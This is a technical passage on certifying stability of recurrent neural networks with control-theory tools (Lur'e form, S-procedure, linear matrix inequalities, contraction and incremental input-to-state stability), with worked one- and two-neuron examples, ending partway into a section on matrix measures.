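# Contraction, Lyapunov and integral quadratic constraint certificates for recurrent neural networks

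## What a stability certificate says about a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to model machines and chemical plants, to implement controllers, and to process signals on devices with little memory. Because the hidden state feeds into its own update, a small disturbance may die out or grow, and it is seldom obvious from the trained weights which will happen. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, warn that a learned model with feedback can easily be unstable even when the system that produced its training data is stable.

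A stability certificate is a finite object, such as a matrix, whose checked properties prove a statement about every input sequence, of any length. The statement may be that the hidden state stays within bounds, that the network settles to one resting point, that runs from different starting states converge, or that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. Stability certificates come from control theory.

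### The network as a feedback loop

The plain recurrent network has the update

$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(W h_t + U u_t + b),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ the input, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a bias vector, and the activation $\sigma$ (tanh, say, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero) acts on each coordinate separately.

For a fixed sequence length, one can unroll a recurrent network into a feedforward network and check it with a solver-based verifier, but the result does not guarantee anything about the next length. For example, a single neuron with $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.01\,h_t)$ and $h_0 = 1$ stays below 2 for the first 69 steps and exceeds 2 at the 70th. Checking lengths one by one never finishes, and each check is larger than the last. A certificate instead uses an inequality about a single step that holds at every state, so applying it repeatedly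 covers all lengths.

To find such an inequality, control theorists separate the linear part of the network from the activations. The result is the Lur'e form, a linear system in feedback with a simple nonlinearity:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B w_t + B_u u_t, \qquad v_t = C x_t + D u_t, \qquad w_t = \sigma(v_t).$$

The plain network fits this form with $A = 0$, $B = I$, $B_u = 0$, $C = W$ and $D = U$. The bias cancels when one run is subtracted from another. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, point out that the input of a plain recurrent network enters inside the nonlinearity, whereas the classical Lur'e system adds it outside. Because of this difference, some older results on controller design don't apply, but the stability analysis still does.

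Everything nonlinear now sits in $\sigma$, and the analyst replaces $\sigma$ by an inequality that it always satisfies. An activation is slope-restricted in $[0,1]$ if

$$0 \le \frac{\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)}{a-b} \le 1 \quad \text{for all } a \ne b.$$

ReLU and tanh both satisfy this slope condition. It is equivalent to $\Delta w\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$, where $\Delta v$ is a change in a neuron's input and $\Delta w$ is the resulting change in its output. This form is convenient because it is quadratic. A sector bound is weaker, since it fixes $b = 0$ and requires only that $\sigma(a)/a$ lie in $[0,1]$. The SiLU activation, $v$ times the logistic function of $v$, satisfies the sector bound but not the slope condition, because $\sigma(v)/v$ always lies between 0 and 1 while the slope rises to about 1.1 and dips to about −0.1. A sector bound can support claims about the distance of one run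 from the origin, but claims about the distance between two arbitrary runs need the slope condition.

### The properties that people certify

Consider first a network without input, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ with $f(0) = 0$. A Lyapunov function for it is a non-negative function $V$ of the state that drops at every step by at least a fixed multiple of the squared state:

$$V(x) - V(f(x)) \ge \varepsilon |x|^2 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

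When we sum this inequality from step 0 to step $T$, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel, leaving $\sum_{t=0}^{T} |x_t|^2 \le V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ for every $T$. Because the bound doesn't depend on $T$, the terms must go to zero, so every run converges to the origin. Nearly all certificates for recurrent networks are more elaborate versions of this argument.

Contraction concerns two runs instead of one. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a network contracting if any two state trajectories under the same input satisfy

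$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le K \alpha^t\, |x^a_0 - x^b_0|$$

for some $K > 0$ and some contraction factor $\alpha$ in $[0,1)$. Contraction means that the network forgets its starting state, and a factor closer to 1 means slower forgetting. The simplest example, according to *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024), is a linear system whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle. The constant $K$ leaves room for a gap that grows before it shrinks. The matrix with rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0,\,0)$ turns the gap $(0,1)$ into $(2,0)$, twice as long, and only then halves it at every step; here $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K$ is a little above 4. For this reason a good certificate also searches for a way of measuring distance in which the gap shrinks from the start.

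Two further properties let the input vary. In their discrete-time versions, which Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, set out for recurrent networks, input-to-state stability (ISS) means

$$|x_t| \le \beta(|x_0|, t) + \kappa\big(\max_s |u_s|\big),$$

and incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) means

$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le \beta(|x^a_0 - x^b_0|, t) + \kappa\big(\max_s |u^a_s - u^b_s|\big).$$

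The function $\beta$ increases with its first argument and decays to zero over time, and $\kappa$ increases from zero. The state of an ISS network stays bounded when its inputs are bounded. In a δISS network, two runs with nearly equal inputs end up in nearly equal states, whatever their initial states.

The incremental gain measures total change instead of the largest change. A network has incremental gain at most $\gamma$ if, for any two input sequences from the same starting state and any $T$, the outputs $y$ satisfy

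$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} |y^a_t - y^b_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} |u^a_t - u^b_t|^2.$$

Machine-learning papers call the same number an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound. This bound is one example of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a quadratic inequality, summed over time, that a component's inputs and outputs always satisfy.

An invariant set is a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave under any allowed input. A tanh network has one, the box $[-1,1]^n$, because tanh only produces values between −1 and 1. Certifying that the state stays in this box would add nothing, so a certificate for a tanh network is useful for what it proves about sensitivity and forgetting. ReLU has no upper bound, so for a ReLU network even boundedness needs a proof. For example, with $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.1\,h_t + u_t)$, zero input and a starting state of 1, the state exceeds 13,000 after 100 steps.

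### Proving one inequality from another

To turn these definitions into a computation, one needs a way to derive the wanted inequality from the known facts about the activations. The standard device is the S-procedure. Suppose a quadratic expression $q_1(z)$ is known to be non-negative for every $z$ that can occur, and the goal is to show the same for $q_0(z)$. It is enough to find a number $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

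$$q_0(z) - \lambda\, q_1(z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ whatsoever},$$

because then $q_0(z) \ge \lambda q_1(z) \ge 0$ wherever $q_1(z) \ge 0$. The weight $\lambda$ is a multiplier.

The one-neuron network $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$ shows the device at work. Let two runs receive the same input, let $e$ be the gap between their states now, and let $w$ be the gap one step later. The slope restriction gives $w\,(0.8e - w) \ge 0$. The wanted statement is $\alpha^2 e^2 - w^2 \ge 0$, with $\alpha$ as small as possible. Subtract the known expression with multiplier 2:

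$$\alpha^2 e^2 - w^2 - 2w(0.8e - w) = (w - 0.8e)^2 + (\alpha^2 - 0.64)\,e^2.$$

The right-hand side is non-negative for all $e$ and $w$ when $\alpha \ge 0.8$. The pair $\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = 0.8$ is therefore a complete certificate that the gap shrinks by at least a fifth at every step. The bound depends on the multiplier $\lambda$, and with $\lambda = 3$ the same method proves only $\alpha \approx 0.85$.

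A computer can make that choice. For a general $\lambda$, the expression is non-negative exactly when the symmetric matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} \alpha^2 & -0.4\lambda \\ -0.4\lambda & \lambda - 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, meaning that the quadratic expression it defines never goes below zero. Its entries depend affinely on the unknowns $\alpha^2$ and $\lambda$, and a condition of this kind is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising a linear function of the unknowns, here just $\alpha^2$, under such conditions is a semidefinite program (SDP). The attraction, as Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) stresses, is that algorithms solve these problems efficiently and globally: they find the best solution or determine that none exists. For a network with many neurons a matrix $P$ takes over the measurement of distance, and the test for contraction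 becomes a larger LMI of the same type.

A certificate's conservatism is the gap between what it proves and what is true of the network. Part of it comes from the S-procedure. With a single known inequality, a multiplier exists whenever the statement to be proved is true, provided that the known expression is strictly positive somewhere. With several inequalities, the existence of multipliers is still sufficient but no longer necessary. A layer of $n$ neurons supplies at least $n$ inequalities, so the method can fail to prove a true statement. The inequalities themselves add more conservatism because they hold for every activation with slopes in $[0,1]$, while the network uses only one of these activations. No choice of multipliers can remove this part.

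### What the bound means for one neuron

Now let the two inputs differ as well. Since tanh never stretches a difference, the gap $e_t$ between the states satisfies

$$|e_{t+1}| \le 0.8\,|e_t| + |u^a_t - u^b_t|.$$

Applying this repeatedly produces a geometric series, $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$, and hence

$$|e_t| \le 0.8^t\,|e_0| + 5 \max_s |u^a_s - u^b_s|.$$

This is a δISS bound with explicit constants, and it holds for sequences of any length. After 20 steps, at most about 1.2 per cent of the initial gap remains. Summing the same series gives an incremental gain of at most 5 from input to state.

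The constant 5 is the best possible for tiny input changes around zero, where tanh is almost the identity and a small constant input $\epsilon$ moves the resting state by almost $5\epsilon$. For large changes the bound is loose. Under a constant input of 1, the state settles near 0.94, while the bound allows a distance of 5 from the run with zero input. Two states in $[-1,1]$ can never be more than 2 apart, so the input term is informative only when the inputs differ by less than 0.4. The same derivation works for ReLU, but nothing else limits the gap between states in that case, so the 5 is useful for large changes too.

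### Which property implies which

For linear systems these distinctions mostly disappear. Stability of the origin is equivalent to convergence of all runs to each other, as Manchester and colleagues note, because the difference of two runs with the same input obeys the same equation as a single run without input. This equivalence does not hold for nonlinear networks, so a reader has to know which property a certificate covers.

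| A network with this property | also has | on condition that |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | one equilibrium that attracts every run | the input is constant |
| Contraction | δISS and a finite incremental gain | $K$ and $\alpha$ hold for all inputs, and the update and output are Lipschitz |
| Contraction | bounded states | one step from the zero state always lands in a bounded region, or a bounded, closed invariant set exists |
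| δISS | ISS | zero state and zero input give zero state |
| ISS | bounded states | the inputs are bounded |
| ISS | convergence to the origin | the input is zero |

"Lipschitz" means that a change in the argument changes the result by at most a fixed multiple. One can derive δISS from contraction by switching one input sequence into the other a single time step at a time. Each switch moves the next state by a bounded amount, contraction shrinks the effect from then on, and the effects add up to a geometric series, as they did for the single neuron. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives both convergence and an incremental gain bound from a single linear matrix inequality (LMI). A standard consequence of contraction is that the network has a single attracting equilibrium under constant input. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction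 Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) states this for any time-invariant contracting system.

The condition on bounded states is easy to overlook, but contraction alone does not keep states bounded. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives the example $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 - t/2 - 1$. The distance between any two runs halves at each step, so all runs converge to each other. However, the run that starts from zero at time zero is at $-t$ at time $t$, and all the other runs also go to minus infinity. This happens because the term $-t/2$ acts as an unbounded input. A contracting ReLU network with bounded inputs meets the condition in the table and therefore has bounded states.

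δISS implies ISS if a network at zero with zero input stays at zero, as D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) assume in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*. Taking this constant zero trajectory as the second trajectory in the δISS inequality gives the ISS inequality. Biases usually violate the assumption, and so does the logistic activation, whose value at zero is one half. For such networks, one has to measure distance from the equilibrium under zero input instead of from the origin.

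Most of the converses are false. A bounded network need not forget its initial state. The neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ stays in $[-1,1]$, but runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end near 0.96 and −0.96. Larger sigmoid networks can be chaotic while staying bounded, with nearby runs separating quickly. Convergence without input also does not guarantee a bounded state under bounded input. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the continuous-time system $\dot x = -\arctan x + u$, which returns to zero without input. Its restoring term never exceeds $\pi/2$ in magnitude, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. A finite gain bounds the output but not necessarily the hidden state. If a network's output copies its input, the gain is 1 even if the hidden state doubles at every step.

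Even when every run converges to one particular bounded trajectory, runs that start near each other can also move far apart before they converge. Tran and colleagues construct a system in which each step halves a run's distance to a reference trajectory and rotates the run around it by an angle that depends on that distance. Two runs that are far from the reference but only $\pi$ apart can land on opposite sides of it one step later, and the further out they start, the larger the separation. This cannot happen on a closed, bounded invariant set if the update is Lipschitz there, which rules it out for tanh networks. A stable network can still converge too slowly to pass a contraction test. For example, the map $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$ has slopes between 0 and 1, which makes it a one-neuron network with recurrent weight 1. All its runs go to zero, but a run that starts at 1 is still near 0.1 after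 100 steps and near 0.01 after 10,000. No contraction factor below 1 describes this decay, so a contraction test must reject the network even though it is stable.

No test can decide stability for every recurrent network. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) restates a theorem of Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis about the system $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(A x_t)$, where sat clips each coordinate to $[-1,1]$. This system is a plain recurrent network with no input and a piecewise linear activation similar to tanh. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix $A$, whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that all runs converge to it and runs that start close to it stay close. The problem remains undecidable when runs start with every coordinate in $[-1,1]$, where they obviously stay bounded.

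Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extended the result to linear systems in a loop with ReLU networks by writing the saturation function as a difference of two ReLUs and a constant. So no formula computed from the weights can bound the size of the semidefinite program needed to prove stability. The system is stable if the program has a solution, but may be stable or unstable if it has none.

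## From activation slopes to a contraction test

The certificate for the single tanh neuron extends to networks of any size if every neuron gets a multiplier of its own.

### The derivation

Suppose we run the plain network twice with the same input sequence but different starting states. At some step, let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two states, $\Delta v$ the difference between the inputs to the activations, and $\Delta w$ the difference between their outputs. The external input and the bias cancel when we subtract, so $\Delta v = W\Delta x$. In the plain network, $\Delta w$ is also the difference between the states one step later.

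Each neuron $i$ satisfies the slope inequality $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$. Multiply it by a positive weight $q_i$ and add up the results. With $Q$ as the diagonal matrix of these weights, this gives

$$\Delta w^\top Q\,(W\Delta x - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

Next, choose a symmetric positive definite matrix $P$ and measure the gap by the quadratic form $V = \Delta x^\top P \Delta x$. The goal is to show that $V$ shrinks by a factor of at least $\alpha^2$ per step:

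$$\Delta w^\top P \Delta w \le \alpha^2\, \Delta x^\top P \Delta x.$$

This only has to hold for pairs $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ that the network can produce. By the S-procedure, it is enough if every pair of vectors satisfies

$$\Delta w^\top P \Delta w - \alpha^2 \Delta x^\top P \Delta x + 2\,\Delta w^\top Q\,(W\Delta x - \Delta w) \le 0.$$

The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$, and it is never positive exactly when

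$$\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & W^\top Q \\ QW & P - 2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means negative semidefinite. For given weights and a given $\alpha$, this is an LMI in $P$ and $Q$. The product $\alpha^2 P$ prevents a solver from treating $\alpha$ as another unknown, so one tries different values and halves the interval each time. With one neuron, $W = 0.8$ and $P = Q = 1$, the matrix reproduces the earlier certificate with $\alpha = 0.8$.

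Applying the result $t$ times gives $V_t \le \alpha^{2t} V_0$. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $P$. Since $V$ lies between $\lambda_{\min}|\Delta x|^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}|\Delta x|^2$, the ordinary distance $|\Delta x|$ satisfies the definition of contraction with $K = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$.

The same steps work for the general Lur'e form, where the next gap is $A\Delta x + B\Delta w$ and $\Delta v = C\Delta x$:

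$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - \alpha^2 P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & C^\top Q \\ QC & -2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

Manchester and colleagues use this kind of argument to train networks as well as analyse them. They treat the product of $Q$ and $C$ as a single unknown, which keeps the condition linear even though the weights are also unknown during training.

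### What P and the multiplier do

The guarantee depends on $P$, which defines the distance in which the gap shrinks at every step and whose eigenvalues determine $K$. $Q$ weights each neuron's slope inequality in the proof but does not appear in the final bound. In the LMI above, $Q$ must be diagonal, while $P$ may have off-diagonal entries.

The reason is that each slope inequality involves a single neuron. An off-diagonal entry of $Q$ would multiply one neuron's change by another's, and the slope condition does not determine the sign of such a product. Identical activations do not make off-diagonal entries valid either. If two neurons share an increasing activation, the one with the larger input has an output at least as large, but a larger change in input can produce a smaller change in output. For example, suppose one ReLU neuron's input rises from −2 to 0 while another's rises from 0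 to 1. The first neuron's input changes more, but its output stays at 0 while the second neuron's output rises by 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a richer class of multipliers was valid for such changes, but Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) explain in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that the claim fails because the change in a neuron's output depends on its input's starting value, which generally differs between neurons. Some multipliers that couple neurons are valid, but they need a more careful construction, which a later section describes.

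### A two-neuron network by hand

If $P$ is diagonal, we can set $Q = P$. The left-hand side of the S-procedure inequality is then largest at $\Delta w = W\Delta x$, and the LMI reduces to

$$W^\top P W \preceq \alpha^2 P.$$

With $P = I$, this requires the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, to be at most $\alpha$. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) traces this norm test to Jaeger's 2001 work on echo state networks. Buehner and Young extended it to diagonal $P$ in 2006, and Miller and Hardt rediscovered the original version in 2018.

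Consider a network with the weights

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.12, so the plain norm test fails. A better multiplier would not help, because the ReLU network can move two states farther apart in one step. Without input or bias, the state $(0,1)$ moves to $(2, 0.5)$ while $(0,0)$ stays fixed, so the distance between them grows from 1 to about 2.06.

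Now take $P = \mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$, which counts a gap in the first neuron at a tenth of its size. Then

$$\alpha^2 P - W^\top P W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.01\alpha^2 - 0.0025 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & \alpha^2 - 0.29 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative. The determinant condition is $(\alpha^2 - 0.25)(\alpha^2 - 0.29) \ge 0.01$, which gives $\alpha^2 \ge 0.372$ and a contraction factor of about 0.61. The eigenvalues of $P$ have ratio 100, so $K = 10$.

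The value of $K$ is close to the best possible. In the ReLU example, the gap after five steps is about 0.63, while $0.61^5$ is about 0.084. Any bound with the factor 0.61 therefore needs a $K$ of at least 7.4.

We can lower the factor $\alpha$ by accepting a larger $K$. With $P = \mathrm{diag}(0.0001,\,1)$, $\alpha$ falls to 0.51, but $K$ rises to 100. No finite $K$ allows $\alpha = 0.5$, because the gap between the two ReLU runs decays like $t \cdot 0.5^t$.

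This rescaling works because the second neuron receives nothing from the first. A gap in the second neuron therefore dies out, and after that the first neuron has no gap left to amplify. The connecting weight can be any size. If it is 200 instead of 2 and $P = \mathrm{diag}(10^{-6},\,1)$, the factor is still 0.61 and $K$ is 1,000. Kozachkov and colleagues prove a continuous-time counterpart for triangular weight matrices of any size.

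### Eight conditions

Gokhale and colleagues (2026) carried out the derivation for two architectures, two classes of activation, and discrete and continuous time. A firing-rate network applies the activation after the weights, as the plain recurrent network does, and a Hopfield network applies it before them:

$$\text{firing-rate: } x_{t+1} = \sigma(Wx_t + Bu_t), \qquad \text{Hopfield: } x_{t+1} = W\sigma(x_t) + Bu_t.$$

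In continuous time, the two models become $\dot x = -x + \sigma(Wx + Bu)$ and $\dot x = -x + W\sigma(x) + Bu$. A contraction rate $c$ replaces the factor $\alpha$, and the gap between two trajectories, measured with $P$, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$.

Activations in the first class have slopes in $[-1,1]$, so they never enlarge the difference between two inputs, but they may reverse its sign, as sine does. Their slope inequality is $\Delta v_i^2 - \Delta w_i^2 \ge 0$. Activations in the second class, which includes ReLU and tanh, have slopes in $[0,1]$, so they never decrease. A network contracts if some positive definite $P$ and positive diagonal $Q$ make the matrix in the relevant cell negative semidefinite.

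| Network | Slopes | Discrete time, factor $\alpha$ | Continuous time, rate $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate | $[-1,1]$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P + W^\top Q W & 0 \\ 0 & P - Q \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -2(1-c)P + W^\top Q W & P \\ P & -Q \end{bmatrix}$ |
| Firing-rate | $[0,1]$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & W^\top Q \\ QW & P - 2Q \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -2(1-c)P & P + W^\top Q \\ P + QW & -2Q \end{bmatrix}$ |
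| Hopfield | $[-1,1]$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P + Q & 0 \\ 0 & W^\top P W - Q \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -2(1-c)P + Q & PW \\ W^\top P & -Q \end{bmatrix}$ |
| Hopfield | $[0,1]$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & Q \\ Q & W^\top P W - 2Q \end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -2(1-c)P & PW + Q \\ W^\top P + Q & -2Q \end{bmatrix}$ |

The test needs only small changes for other slope intervals. For slopes between 0 and some $g$, one tests $gW$ instead of $W$. The logistic function has slopes of at most 1/4, so a logistic network only has to pass the test with $W/4$. For a general interval $[k_1, k_2]$, which also covers SiLU, the slope inequality is $(\Delta w_i - k_1\Delta v_i)(k_2\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$, and the derivation continues as before.

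**Schur diagonal stability.** The discrete-time conditions for slopes in $[-1,1]$ simplify further. In the firing-rate case, the two diagonal blocks require $W^\top Q W \preceq \alpha^2 P$ and $P \preceq Q$, which together give $W^\top Q W \preceq \alpha^2 Q$. Conversely, if a diagonal $Q$ satisfies this inequality, then $P = Q$ satisfies the original condition, so allowing off-diagonal entries in $P$ does not make the condition easier to satisfy. A matrix $W$ is Schur diagonally stable if $W^\top Q W \prec Q$ for some positive diagonal $Q$.

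D'Amico and colleagues had derived the same test as a condition for δISS. In their proof, $P$ may have off-diagonal entries only between states that have no nonlinear activation. They also give examples where the test succeeds and simpler ones fail. In one, a small echo state network fails the plain norm test because its recurrent matrix has spectral norm 1.14, but it passes with a diagonal $P$. In another, a test that replaces every weight by its absolute value fails because the resulting matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.225, while the diagonal test, which uses the signs of the weights, succeeds.

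**Inclusions.** Every $W$ that passes for slopes in $[-1,1]$ also passes for slopes in $[0,1]$. One can see this from the identity

$$2\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) = (\Delta v_i^2 - \Delta w_i^2) - (\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)^2.$$

The expression for slopes in $[0,1]$ is never larger than the one for $[-1,1]$, so knowing that it is non-negative is stronger information.

Likewise, every $W$ that passes the discrete-time test with factor $\alpha$ also passes the continuous-time test with rate $c = (1-\alpha^2)/2$, because the two quadratic forms differ by $(\Delta x - \Delta w)^\top P (\Delta x - \Delta w)$, which is never negative. For the two-neuron network above, this gives a rate of about 0.31. The continuous-time condition for slopes in $[0,1]$ therefore accepts the most weight matrices, and the discrete-time condition for slopes in $[-1,1]$ accepts the fewest.

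**Transpose duality.** A matrix $W$ passes a firing-rate test exactly when $W^\top$ passes the corresponding Hopfield test. In continuous time, the proof replaces $P$ and $Q$ by their inverses. A single program can therefore handle both architectures. The two tests accept the same symmetric matrices. In discrete time with slopes in $[-1,1]$, they accept the same matrices even without symmetry, because $W$ is Schur diagonally stable exactly when $W^\top$ is.

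### What monotonicity adds

A single continuous-time neuron with weight −5 shows how much can depend on the sign of the slope:

$$\dot x = -x + \sigma(-5x + u).$$

With weight −5 and an increasing $\sigma$, the neuron inhibits itself. Where the activation has slope $s \in [0,1]$, a small gap grows at the rate $-1 - 5s$, which lies between −6 and −1, so the neuron contracts with rate 1. A decreasing activation with slope −1 would turn the inhibition into excitation, and the gap would grow like $e^{4t}$. Any test that allows slopes in $[-1,1]$ must therefore reject the weight −5. The test for $[0,1]$ accepts it with $P = 5$, $Q = 1$ and $c = 1$, since the off-diagonal entry $P + QW$ is zero and the matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0, -2)$. A single neuron with weight $w$ passes the $[0,1]$ test whenever $w < 1$, but passes each of the other tests only if $|w| < 1$.

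In discrete time, monotonicity makes no difference for one neuron, because a single step with weight −5 can multiply a gap by 5. It can make a difference for two neurons. Consider

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & -0.9 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both neurons receive only the difference $z = x_1 - x_2$, with weights 0.9 and 0.4. With an increasing activation, a change in $z$ moves both outputs in the same direction, so part of the movement cancels in the next difference. The gap in $z$ is multiplied by a number between −0.4 and 0.9. If one activation could be decreasing, the movements could add up to a factor of 1.3. $W$ is therefore not Schur diagonally stable. It does pass the test for slopes in $[0,1]$ with $\alpha = 0.95$, $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,2.25)$ and

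$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here the off-diagonal entries of $P$ are essential, because they make $V$ depend mainly on $x_1 - x_2$.

For symmetric weights in continuous time, the test gives the best possible rate. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues, 2023) showed that if the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $W$ lies between 0 and 1, the network contracts with rate $1 - \lambda$. No better rate can hold for all activations in the class, because the class includes the identity function, for which the rate is exactly $1 - \lambda$. If all eigenvalues are negative, the rate is 1. Gokhale and colleagues recover both results from their LMI with explicit choices of $P$ and $Q$. In discrete time, no search is needed for symmetric weights, because the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix equals its largest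 absolute eigenvalue.

### What "sharp" means

Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp. They explain in the longer version of their work that this means the conditions are the tightest the S-procedure can give with these slope multipliers. Sharpness in this sense does not make the conditions necessary for contraction, as a comparison with an exact check shows.

For any two runs, $\Delta w = DW\Delta x$ for some diagonal matrix $D$ with entries in $[0,1]$, which are the slopes between the two runs' inputs. A continuous-time firing-rate network contracts in the distance defined by $P$, for every activation in the class, exactly when

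$$2P - PDW - W^\top D P \succ 0 \quad \text{for every such } D.$$

This expression depends affinely on $D$, so it is enough to check the corners of the cube $[0,1]^n$, where each neuron's slope is either 0 or 1. Centorrino and colleagues note that there are $2^n$ corners, so a network with 20 neurons has 1,048,576, and a single $P$ must satisfy the matrix inequalities at all of them. For the same network, the sharp test needs one 40 by 40 LMI with 230 unknowns, and solvers handle such problems in polynomial time.

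The corners also matter in discrete time, but if $P$ is diagonal, it is enough to check the one where every slope equals 1. This is the worst case because switching a neuron off cannot lengthen the next gap. The two-neuron calculation above therefore needed only $W$.

The sharp test is exact for a single neuron. With more neurons, the S-procedure has to combine several inequalities, so the test can reject a network that passes the exact check. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo, 2022) points out that some specially structured problems avoid this loss of exactness.

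Even the exact check covers every activation in the class, not just the network's own. Both tests also require a constant $P$, which limits them to weighted Euclidean distances. The next section describes distances based on sums and maxima.

### Lyapunov diagonal stability is not enough

A simpler condition is a useful first filter. If we set $\Delta w = \Delta x$ in the continuous-time test for slopes in $[0,1]$, the inequality becomes

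$$QW + W^\top Q \preceq 2Q - 2cP \prec 2Q.$$

Every network that passes the test therefore satisfies $QW + W^\top Q \prec 2Q$ for some positive diagonal $Q$, which means that $W - I$ is Lyapunov diagonally stable. Revay, Wang and Manchester proved that under this condition, the equation $x = \sigma(Wx + Bu)$ has exactly one solution for each constant input $u$.

The condition does not guarantee contraction, however. The standard counterexample is

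$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & k \\ -k & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Since $W + W^\top = 0$, the condition holds with $Q = I$ for every $k$. Applying the exact check with only the first neuron active, and then with only the second, gives two determinants that are positive only if $p_{22} > (k^2/4)\,p_{11}$ and $p_{11} > (k^2/4)\,p_{22}$, where $p_{11}$ and $p_{22}$ are the diagonal entries of $P$. For $k \ge 2$ these requirements contradict each other, so no constant $P$ exists. For $k < 2$ the sharp test succeeds with $Q = I$, $P = kI$ and rate $1 - k/2$, so in this example it is no more conservative than the exact check.

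Kozachkov and colleagues proved the failure for $k \ge 2$ but left open whether a distance that varies with the state could still establish contraction. A direct calculation shows that it cannot for $k = 4$ with time-varying inputs. A bounded input can keep only the first ReLU neuron active for one unit of time, then only the second for one unit, and so on. Under this input, some small gaps between two runs grow by a factor of about 1.9 in every full cycle.

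Matsuoka showed in 1992 that, under a constant input, the same network settles to a single equilibrium from every starting state. Contraction fails because of the rapid switching between slopes. Kozachkov and colleagues prove that Lyapunov diagonal stability does imply contraction if the slopes change slowly enough along the network's trajectories.

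## Contraction measured in the sum and maximum norms

The Euclidean tests need a semidefinite program because they search for a matrix $P$. Measuring the gap between runs in either of two other norms leads to tests that need only linear programs or eigenvectors. The weighted sum norm (ℓ1) adds up the weighted gaps in the individual neurons, and the weighted maximum norm (ℓ∞) takes the largest of them.

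### The matrix measure

In continuous time, the matrix measure of a square matrix $A$, also called its logarithmic norm, is

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

It is the fastest rate at which a solution of $\dot x = Ax$ can start to grow in the chosen norm, and it can be negative. The 1 by 1 matrix $-5$ has norm 5 but measure −5. For positive weights $\eta_i$ the formulas are:

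| Norm of $x$ | Matrix measure of $A$ |
|---|---|
| ℓ1: $\sum_i \eta_i \lvert x_i\rvert$ | $\max_j \big(a_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_j} \lvert a_{ij}\rvert\big)$ |
| ℓ∞: $\max_i \lvert x_i\rvert/\eta_i$ | $\max_i \big(a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i} \lvert a_{ij}\rvert\big)$ |
| ℓ2: $\sqrt{x^\top P x}$ with $P = \mathrm{diag}(\eta)$ | the smallest $b$ with $PA + A^\top P \preceq 2bP$ |

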